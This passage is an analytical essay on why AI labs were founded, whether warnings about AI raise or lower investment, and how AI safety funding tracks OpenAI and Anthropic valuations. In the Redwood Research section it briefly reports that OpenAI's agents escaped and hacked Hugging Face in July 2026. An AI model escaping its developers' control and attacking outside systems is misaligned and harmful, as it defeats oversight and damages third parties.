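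A PC Gamer journalist who read the case documents concluded that almost everyone involved was obsessed with Hassabis. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same account in 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, though he relied partly on the same emails. Musk and Altman, opponents in the case, also agreed on this point under oath. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

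The trial did not settle which of them had kept to that aim. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge had said early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

The emails are imperfect evidence, because OpenAI selected some of them for publication to rebut Musk. Also, when Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, he presumably already knew how Musk felt about AI, so appealing to that fear was a good way to win a rich man's support. The safety mission helped with hiring too. Musk wrote before the launch that the announcement's "whole point" was to attract top talent, and in 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". Brockman also wrote in private notes, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "It would be nice to be making the billions", but he was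 considering turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, not explaining why he had helped to found it.

Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI's founding is therefore the weakest of the three, and it rests mainly on Altman's own word. None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions Yudkowsky. Altman's opening question, whether anyone could stop AI, is one a reader of Yudkowsky would naturally ask, but other people could have led him to it.

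### Safety money and the founding of Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million, according to a Forbes India profile of Tuna. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Musk gave $38 million in all. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's stock of specialised AI chips from 600 to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them, so the grant could have paid for the chips and about three years of running them.

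Open Philanthropy wanted its grant to OpenAI to bring influence over safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Even someone who thinks founding OpenAI was a terrible mistake can defend the grant, because the company already existed and a board member who understood the dangers might make it safer. Critics reply that the grant turned people who might have lobbied against OpenAI into its partners, and that the money paid for more AI research, whatever the donor intended.

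The board seat had little visible effect on the company's direction. That September, according to a colleague's summary of what Altman had told her, Karnofsky was "irked" by plans for a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

The Microsoft deal led to the next company, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models and had ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter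 controls.

The departures are documented, but the reasons for them come from anonymous sources. People who have just lost a struggle for control of a company have motives besides safety for starting another, and nobody outside the group can know how much each motive mattered.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that they had backed both companies "before it was obvious" that AI labs would make money. By November 2025 the Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. Two years after former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Amazon invested $4 billion in it, and Google, whose lead had prompted the founding of OpenAI, invested $2 billion.

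### From warning to company

The founders reasoned in similar ways. They heard that AI might one day outdo people at everything and became convinced that this was possible, an unusual belief in 2010. A machine dangerous enough to end humanity would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it, so it urgently mattered who built it. They decided that nobody could prevent it, didn't trust whoever was ahead, and started companies to do it better.

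DeepMind's founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Musk and Altman mistrusted Google, Sutskever and Brockman came to mistrust Musk, and Amodei mistrusted Altman's OpenAI. Each new company gave the next founder a reason to start another. In the earlier model, this feedback runs mostly through changes in AI itself (the h term), so it could operate for years with very little public attention.

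A warning that AI may kill everyone is most obviously a reason not to build it. OpenAI's founders justified building it on the premise that nobody can stop AI. Their argument depended on this premise more than any other, but they gave it little scrutiny in their emails, and Altman dealt with it in one sentence. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, since people who accept it and start laboratories stop campaigning for restraint. In June 2015, for example, Altman told Musk that a planned letter about regulation should wait until the lab was under way.

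A more cynical explanation is that ambitious people wanted to build AGI anyway and used the warnings as a flattering justification. The private emails are evidence against the simplest version of this, because in them the founders worried about dictatorship and safety. But sincere fear and ambition can both lead the same person to build AGI.

### Whether someone would have built it anyway

The case that companies would have pursued AI without the warnings starts in 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students published a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which recognised objects in photographs more accurately than other scientists had expected. When Baidu offered them $12 million to join it, they held an auction. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Hinton's group stopped the auction at $44 million, while bids were still rising, and went to Google.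 Three of the four bidders were large companies with ordinary commercial reasons to want AI. By the end of the year Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind. All this happened before Bostrom's book was published and three years before OpenAI was founded.

Sutskever's emails give a technical reason to think the same. He argued in 2017 that the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades and had only needed faster hardware. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI the year before to direct AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk in 2018 that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. If they were right, AI would have improved as chips did, regardless of who worried about it. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies today's chatbots.

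Google had built language models before ChatGPT but had not put them at the centre of its strategy, and it had to rush out its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at Microsoft had doubted OpenAI's claims when Microsoft invested, according to the Associated Press's *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. Microsoft wanted to compete with Google and might have found another way, but it did so through OpenAI, a laboratory that existed because of fears about Google.

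Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, partly because of competition with China. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. The reviewer adds that Altman and Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI seem to have had nothing to do with China, and the emails support this. China comes up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans as "another reason" to change a structure the founders were already rethinking.

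Large companies would probably have built powerful neural networks even without the warnings, at a pace set mostly by hardware. The warnings plausibly changed which organisations led and how many there were. They plausibly also changed when the public got to use the results, though the history doesn't show by how many years.

### Whether worried founders made the field more careful

DeepMind's founders refused to sell the company unless the buyer promised to keep their technology out of military use and to put AGI under an independent board. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to these conditions. Google accepted them. Founders who had never thought about the dangers of AI probably would not have asked for them.

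The companies abandoned these promises to restrain themselves when keeping them became expensive. Millicosm calls the oversight plan a complete failure, since DeepMind now has no oversight committee and Google sells military technology to the US government. OpenAI's non-profit board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 because its members no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity, but it backed down within five days under pressure from investors and staff. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book also counts a health review panel at DeepMind as a failure.

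Rivalry among companies founded for safety's sake may also have made them less careful. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If so, competition from a more cautious company hastened the release that ended the industry's habit of holding models back. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". In October 2022 Altman had recommended a course of action to OpenAI's board partly because it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded, according to an email quoted by Willison (2026).

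Joshua Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who disclosed his financial interest, gave the best short defence of the founders in the week of Altman's dismissal. He had strongly opposed commercialising AI in 2019 because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. By 2023 he judged Altman's safety record "far from perfect" but much better than the next most likely outcomes. He was right to compare the record with the likely alternatives, although nobody can observe them.

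Yudkowsky is far bleaker about OpenAI's founding, which he believes destroyed the beginnings of cooperation among the few people who took AGI seriously. Digital Wala India reports that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created and thought, "We will not rise above." His argument is strong because when only a handful of people are trying to build something, they can agree to slow down near the end. Hassabis hoped for this, with a single team of the best scientists working in seclusion on safe superintelligence. Each additional laboratory, even a careful one, makes such an agreement harder because rivals have to keep up with it. Extra caution inside one company cannot make up for that if the danger depends on how fast the whole field moves.

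His opponents reply that cooperation would not have survived anyway. Google owned DeepMind before OpenAI existed, Hinton's auction had shown what companies would pay for talent, and Hassabis sold because he couldn't afford to stay independent. Without the warnings, they argue, people with no interest in safety would now run the leading laboratories. Instead, several are run by people who have worried about AI for a decade or more, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest companies publicly called for a slowdown. Executives who had never heard the argument for caution would have been much less likely to do that.

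Both sides could be right about different periods. While Google was ahead and felt no pressure, it held back its chatbots, which fits Yudkowsky's belief that fewer rivals meant a slower field. After ChatGPT, Google dropped that restraint, and executives who understood the danger were more useful than ones who didn't. Whether having them in charge justified the race that put them there depends mainly on how long Google would otherwise have waited.

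## Whether warnings raise or lower investment in AI

The early backers of DeepMind and OpenAI were a handful of rich people, several of whom knew the people giving the warnings. By early 2026, companies were spending far more, about $650 billion a year on AI, or 2% of US output, according to Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). Most of the shareholders behind that spending presumably learn about AI's dangers from the news, and people disagree about how alarming news affects their willingness to invest.

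Some critics think that warnings about dangerous AI advertise the product, because a machine that could replace every office worker could also earn its owner much of those workers' pay. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claim that its product will transform society but condemns the transformation, without checking whether the product works.

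Some evidence suggests that journalists take their lead on AI from the companies that sell it. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports Vinsel's idea only in part, because much of that coverage was praise and most of the research Nielsen cites predates the generative AI boom. Early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between great promise and imminent danger.

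People who call warnings marketing often mean both that companies issue them to increase sales and that the warnings work. Outsiders can't easily check a company's motives, and some founders went into AI because the warnings frightened them. The effect on investors is easier to check and need not depend on the motive, since a warning can attract or deter buyers whether or not it is sincere.

Economists have reasons to expect alarm to reduce investment. When nobody knows how a technology will turn out, it makes sense to wait. A company that postpones a new call centre for a year may learn whether AI will make it useless, and an employee who fears for their job may save instead of buying a car. If enough people and companies wait, spending and share prices fall.

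Both sides could be right, because they may have different investments in mind. A warning that AI will soon write software as well as people do is bad news for a firm that sells software subscriptions and good news for a firm that sells AI chips. An average for the whole stock market combines both effects.

### The AI Uncertainty Index

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, tried to measure how uncertainty about AI affects the US economy. He started with 34,187 articles from January 1979 to April 2025 that the news database Factiva had tagged as about AI. He kept those from 20 large newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and dropped editorials, columns, interviews and letters.

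An article counts towards the index if it contains at least one word from each of three groups. The AI group includes "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and the names of companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Nvidia. The economy group includes "productivity", "wage", "job" and "growth". The uncertainty group includes "risk", "unpredictable" and "volatile". Reyes turns the monthly counts into shares, gives less weight to outlets whose coverage swings a lot, and sets the 2016–2022 average to 100.

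The keywords include company names such as Amazon and Apple, which newspapers write about for many reasons. This does little harm, because Factiva's tag already limits the pool to articles about AI. But the tag also means that the AI keywords exclude few articles, and the other two groups of keywords are easy to satisfy. An article about Apple's latest chatbot that mentions "sales growth" and "a risk for investors" counts as much as one about mass unemployment. The lists contain nothing about extinction or loss of control, and by dropping columns and interviews Reyes leaves out many of the places where people publish such warnings. His index measures economic uncertainty in news about AI, which is very different from fear of catastrophe.

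Three of the index's largest jumps came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4; in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI; and in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Only the executive order was mainly about danger. The index hardly moved during the Covid-19 crash of 2020, when other measures of uncertainty rose sharply, so it seems to measure something specific to AI.

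To estimate the effects, Reyes used monthly US data from January 2016 to April 2025 on the index, the S&P 500, hourly wages, weekly hours, employment and industrial production. His model predicts each series from recent values of all six and treats the prediction errors as surprises. To isolate the surprises that came from AI news, he used an instrument, a variable that moves with those surprises and, by assumption, with no others.

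His simplest instrument flags the months when the index was in its top 5%, about six months out of 112. Share prices rose after such a surprise. Reyes took this to mean that the index mixes worry with good news about AI, so he built a twin index that counts articles the same way but doesn't require an uncertainty word. He used the twin to predict the original index and kept the part the twin did not predict. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI and the economy in each of two months, and 60 mention uncertainty in the first month and 70 in the second. The leftover part is higher in the second month, although the amount of AI news is the same.

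The table shows the estimated response to a surprise of typical size (one standard deviation).

| | Whole index | Uncertainty part only |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | up 0.6% at once, still about 0.2% up after three years | down 1.1% at once, still down after three years |
| Weekly hours | down less than 0.1%, recovering within months | down nearly 0.2%, recovering after about ten months |
| Hourly wages | close to zero | down 0.1% at once, later nearly 0.2%, still down after three years |
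| Employment | brief rise | down 0.1%, which could be chance |
| Industrial production | slight, brief rise | down 0.2%, then recovering |

The leftover part makes up only 1% of the variation in the index. The other 99% follows how much newspapers write about AI and the economy, and share prices rose when they wrote a lot. In Reyes's estimates, a very high reading went with higher share prices, though someone who had heard only the index's name and that AI uncertainty lowers share prices would naturally expect the opposite.

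The 1.1% fall is also one of his less reliable estimates. It depends on how closely the leftover part moves with surprises in share prices, and the t-statistic for that link is −1.38. Economists usually look for a value above 2 or below −2. For hours it is −2.23. He reports 68% ranges around his estimates, which are about half as wide as the 95% ranges researchers more often report. His model also attributes 28% of the surprises in wages after three years to the uncertainty part, which is a lot to attribute to 1% of an index.

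Causation may also run the other way, because journalists use words like "volatile" and "risk" when share prices have just fallen. DeepSeek's release caused Nvidia's shares to fall, and articles that month reported the fall. Reyes tested whether surprises in two gauges of stock market volatility, one of them for the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, could explain his leftover series, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against reverse causation, but a test on 112 months can miss a modest link.

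Reyes suggests that wages fall because people who can't tell which skills will keep their value are in a weak position to bargain. If so, pay should fall most in the industries where AI can do most of the work. But in the eight industries he examined, wages had done better in the more exposed ones six months after a surprise, and in finance they had risen. Although eight industries are too few to settle the matter, the pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that fear of replacement holds down pay.

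Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks*, studied only technology shares, using five-minute prices from January 2015 to March 2026. More newspaper coverage of AI predicted a higher risk of a crash, which they attributed to investors' attention and fear of missing out. On that reading, heavy coverage first draws in buyers, which leaves prices with further to fall. The effect of explicitly uncertain coverage was less consistent and depended on the state of the market.

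### Citrini's memo and the market

Newspaper indices count product launches along with warnings, so the Citrini essay of February 2026, which contained no new facts, is a useful test of how warnings affect investment. According to its preface, quoted in Business Today's *Meet Alap Shah* (2026), the essay was not "bear porn or AI doomer fan-fiction" and its only purpose was to model a neglected scenario.

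The scenario in Citrini (2026) depends on companies cutting their total costs by spending more on AI. In its example, a company's annual spending on staff falls from $100 million to $70 million while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million, which cuts the total from $105 million to $90 million. Falling sales therefore give the company no reason to buy less AI, and may push it to replace more staff. The people it lays off spend less, so other companies lose sales and replace staff too. Citrini called this "a feedback loop with no natural brake", and estimated that white-collar workers account for half of US employment and about three quarters of discretionary spending.

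The essay spread quickly. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, reports 16 million readers on X, though this probably means views. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish". On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1%. Besides IBM and American Express, the private-equity firm KKR fell 9% and the delivery company DoorDash fell 6.6%.

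Linas credits the essay with too much by attributing all of this to it. President Trump had just raised tariffs, and IBM's fall followed Anthropic's launch of new coding tools. Other losses do resemble the essay's scenario. Citrini had named American Express as the card company that AI would hit hardest, because it depends on well-paid office workers and on fees that AI shopping agents could avoid. The scenario also had software companies owned by private-equity firms defaulting on billions in loans, and KKR is in that business. A tariff shock would not obviously hit American Express and KKR especially hard. Which companies' shares fell is better evidence of the essay's influence than the fall in the index, though it comes from a single day.

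Investors had also been selling on similar fears for weeks. According to *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026), new abilities in Anthropic's Claude had already helped to wipe $2 trillion off the value of companies that sell software subscriptions. Citrini wrote on 11 February that AI agents had not needed to harm these companies' business, because "The threat of a threat was enough to reprice them." Six days later, in the Citadel Securities strategy note *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, Flight (2026) complained that fear of AI replacing workers was driving markets while the economic data moved in the opposite direction. An essay published during a sell-off may do little more than influence which stocks investors sell next. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times thought an expensive market was simply "looking for an excuse to fall".

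Frank Flight also wrote Citadel Securities' rebuttal of the essay. Besides pointing to job postings and the cost of computing, he argued that people were confusing how fast AI can improve with how fast companies can adopt it. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and survey data showed no surge in the share of people using AI at work every day. His main economic argument was that, as a matter of accounting, somebody buys everything an economy produces, so output can't boom while total spending collapses. If AI raises output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

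The accounting is right, but it doesn't specify who does the spending. The technology investor Paul Kedrosky pointed Armstrong to the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw a similar pattern in recent US data, with profits gaining on wages. Such a pattern could hurt companies that sell to the middle class even without a depression.

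The essay's scenario could be very good for companies that sell AI. In its imaginary 2028, Nvidia is still posting record revenues and the largest technology companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. A reader who believed the essay would have had reason to sell American Express but not Nvidia. Citrini's note of 11 February had given roughly this advice, with money moving "out of bits and into atoms", such as electrical steel and jet-engine materials. Other investors were making the same move under the label HALO, for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". The essay therefore fits both accounts of warnings. It frightened people away from some shares, but it also described AI as so powerful that its suppliers would prosper even as the economy around them declined.

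It also advertised its publisher. Citrini sells investment research, and an essay that 16 million people see is good publicity, whatever its purpose. (The attention was not all welcome. In April the firm joked that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, "only semi-credible ones".)

How much the fall mattered depends on how long it lasted. On 24 February Lichtenberg noted that the S&P 500 was down less than 2% over the past month and only weeks away from a record high. His article, Bloomberg's and the rebuttal all date from the same week, too early to show whether American Express and KKR shares recovered. If they recovered within days, investors had reacted to a story and then changed their minds, but if they stayed down, the essay may have described a risk that earlier prices did not reflect.

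A lasting fall in share prices could also bring about part of what the essay described, because people spend less when their savings shrink. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall, sustained through the second quarter of 2026, would take about 0.5 percentage points off US growth. By simple proportion, the 1% lost on 23 February would have taken off about 0.05 points if it had lasted that long. That is a substantial sum but far short of a depression, and the essay caused at most part of it.

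### Visible AI news and venture capital

Buying a company's shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money. Venture capital, which investors put into young companies in return for a stake, pays directly for new AI work. Any free advertising from warnings should help venture funding most, since most start-ups are little known.

*AI as a Signal* (Cogliati, 2025), a student thesis at Utrecht University, compared the funding of start-ups that used AI with the funding of others, before and after two events. There was no general surge of money into AI start-ups after Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Money did flow in after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, mostly to start-ups already at later stages. Cogliati's explanation is that few investors could see what the transformer meant, while anyone could try ChatGPT.

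The contrast is good evidence that visibility matters, because ChatGPT depends on the transformer, which was arguably the more important invention. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted such a product, which nobody knew in 2017. That demand gave investors a reason to fund AI start-ups regardless of press attention, so the launch may have caused both the news coverage and the funding.

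In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) counted the sentences about AI in the calls where managers present quarterly results to investors. The number rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release, and most of the sentences were positive. The open letters about extinction came out in the same months, so the warnings did not dominate what investors heard on these calls.

In *The role of media memorability in facilitating startups' access to venture capital*, Toschi, Torrisi and Fronzetti Colladon (2025) followed 197 British micro- and nanotechnology start-ups, founded between 1995 and 2004, until the end of 2010. Like AI, the field was new and hard for outsiders to judge. By the end, 66 of the firms had received venture capital. The press had mentioned 86% of those and 62% of the rest.

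Toschi and colleagues collected 1,294 articles about the firms and gave each firm a yearly score for how memorable its coverage was. A firm scores high if the press repeats its name often, associates it with words that rarely go with other names, and mentions it in connection with subjects that seldom appear together. Coverage of a firm that used a new nanomaterial to put DNA into cells, for instance, might link genetic disorders with nanotechnology. They then estimated how the score affected a firm's chance of getting its first venture capital in a given year, controlling for patents, scientific publications, the directors' backgrounds and location.

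An increase of one unit in the score went with a 67% higher rate of first funding. (The paper describes this as a 1% increase in the score, but a ratio of this kind refers to a whole unit of the scale.) The figure was 44% when articles were simply counted. Favourable coverage also helped, but memorable coverage helped about as much whether or not it was favourable. If AI investors behave the same way, an alarming article could help a company as long as investors remembered the company's name.

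The finding may not extend that far, for two reasons. First, most of the articles that took a view of a firm were positive, so the study mainly compares praise with neutral reporting and provides little evidence about bad press. Nanotechnology had a doomsday scenario in those years, in which self-copying machines consume the planet, but the researchers scored the tone towards each firm, not towards the field. Second, a good entrepreneur may attract both journalists and investors, in which case the coverage may be only a sign of the talent that brought in the funding. A venture capitalist whom Toschi and colleagues interviewed thought that memorable coverage shows how well an entrepreneur can communicate an idea.

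### Telling danger from capability

None of these studies separates attention to AI's danger from attention to its capability. Reyes separates uncertain news from other news, but he counts doubts about whether AI will be profitable as uncertainty. Cogliati studied two advances in capability, and Toschi and colleagues measured whether the press praised or criticised a firm, not whether it called the technology dangerous.

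Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, sorted US companies into five groups by how much managers and analysts talked about AI in conference calls, then compared the market-adjusted stock returns of the top and bottom groups after two events. In the ten trading days after ChatGPT's launch, the companies that talked most about AI outperformed those that talked least by 1.49 percentage points. After Biden's executive order of October 2023, they underperformed by 1.84 points. Small companies accounted for much of the gain and large ones for much of the loss, which does not fit well with the accusation that big AI companies want regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals.

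So news of a new ability raised the share prices of companies involved with AI, and news of a government acting on AI's dangers lowered them. This suggests that warnings may reduce investment mainly when they lead to rules that cost companies money, and may have little effect on share prices by themselves. But investors may have sold because of the order's provisions, not because of the dangers that prompted it. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 might have served as a check, since it should have pushed the same shares up, but DeepSeek released its model that month and US technology shares fell sharply, which makes any effect of the revocation hard to isolate.

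A better test would separate warnings that AI will be too powerful, such as that it may wipe out humanity or replace every office worker, from warnings that it works badly, such as that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a hiring program discriminates. If the advertising theory is right, the first kind should raise the shares of companies that make AI and its chips, because it implies that the product will be extraordinarily capable, while the second kind should lower them. If alarm mostly frightens investors, both kinds should lower them. A language model could sort the articles, much as Iacoviello and Tong used one to score news about war. The test would need separate share prices for AI suppliers and for the companies that AI threatens, since the February sell-off shows how easily a single average can hide opposite price movements.

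## Why money for AI safety work depends on AI company valuations

Much of the money that philanthropists plan to spend on AI safety work in the next few years is held as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The budgets of people who check on these companies may therefore come to rise and fall with the companies' value.

### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mostly gives away Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists yearly totals for technical AI safety research, security and bringing new people into the field. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

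The other very rich funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that received 26% of OpenAI in the company's October 2025 restructuring. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026) and about $41 million in 2025 (New York Times, quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*).

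| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $7.6 million | $41 million | $1 billion approved |

The OpenAI Foundation's row covers much more than AI safety. In 2024 it made two notable safety grants, totalling $1.95 million. In 2025 nearly all its money went to community organisations, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that health would be a major focus in 2026. It also plans to support independent testing of AI models, under a programme that includes preparing for biological threats.

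Governments pay for AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks these institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropists should build up expertise until governments are ready to regulate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that public budgets are far larger than anything donors could give. A government could therefore afford to fund this work without relying on the stock market.

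Anthropic's founders and staff are the newest source of money for AI safety work. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company matches its employees' donations of shares.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is an example of how this money pays for scrutiny. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it in 2021, totalling $9.42 million, and later another $10.7 million over 18 months. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a further $36 million grant in November 2025. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years.

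In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI valuations. (A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.) That describes the money donors expect better than the money that paid for Redwood. Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable wealth, had about $10 billion, according to Observer's survey of AI donors. The couple's Anthropic stake was small by comparison in late 2025, though it is presumably worth much more now. Redwood could have received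 its $36 million even if Anthropic had failed. A general crash in technology shares could still reduce such funding, since Facebook's parent company also spends heavily on AI.

### The projection of $40 billion a year

Berger told Smith that new giving from AI wealth could reach "$40-ish billion" a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market in 2026. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give to charity.

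The figure comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $220 billion, which is 26% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. Adding the pledges from Anthropic brought the total to about $370 billion. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion across all causes, including malaria, animal welfare and AI safety.

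Berger thinks both inputs are very uncertain, because they depend on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies". Reich doubts the 10%, saying that in earlier waves of new wealth even rich people who had publicly committed to philanthropy gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Financial advisers encourage newly rich employees to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports 15 to 20%, but said nobody publishes figures for individual funds, so some may sit untouched for decades.

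The table shows how much depends on each assumption. The 5% column is the usual minimum for a private foundation.

| Value of the pledged shares | 10% a year | 5% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $185 billion, if prices halve | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $2.8 billion |

Halving share prices lowers the projection less than assuming that AI donors will give as earlier rich people did. Reich also said they might behave differently, because people who expect AI to bring either catastrophe or general abundance within ten years have little reason to save their money for later.

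### Since Anthropic's listing

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut on record. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13% on the second, during a wider sell-off in AI companies. At the listing price, the co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In proportion to the share price, it was worth about $131 billion after the first day and $114 billion after the second. The $17 billion lost on the second day is roughly seventeen times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

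No charity lost a grant that day, because the founders had not yet given the money away. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. TechCrunch interviews summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* suggest that employees will give mostly to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, whose first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The fund may receive another 2% of the company if the share price reaches $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price. The fund's value would then more than double, because it would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more. This makes the fund depend on the share price even more than the founders' pledge does.

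The other half of Berger's condition has not been met. OpenAI postponed its listing and now expects it in 2027, according to CNBC, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $15–20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% higher than in March, so the foundation is richer on paper than in Ransohoff's essay.

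### What a fall in AI shares would do

Stan worries about a loop in which interest in AI raises the value of AI companies, their shareholders give some of the gain to groups that scrutinise the companies, and those groups' findings become news about AI. The evidence on investment supports the first step for news about what AI can do, but not for news about its dangers. In a crash, the loop would reverse, and the safety groups would lose money at the same time as the industry.

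If AI company valuations fell, money for safety work would shrink faster than AI development, so the reduced need for checking would not fully make up for the lost funding. Anthropic already has the cash from its listing and would keep it if the share price halved, while a pledge of shares would immediately lose half its value. Models that companies have already released would also need testing.

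Grants that run for several years would limit the effect of a fall in AI company valuations, and so would a shortage of grantmakers. In May 2026 Coefficient wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. If the post is right, a moderate fall in valuations would at first reduce only the unspent money.

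Safety groups have been through something similar. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange failed. The head of one animal welfare charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having hundreds of donors at Anthropic would protect a group against one person's disgrace or change of mind, but not against a fall in Anthropic's share price.

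### Whether public attention moves the money

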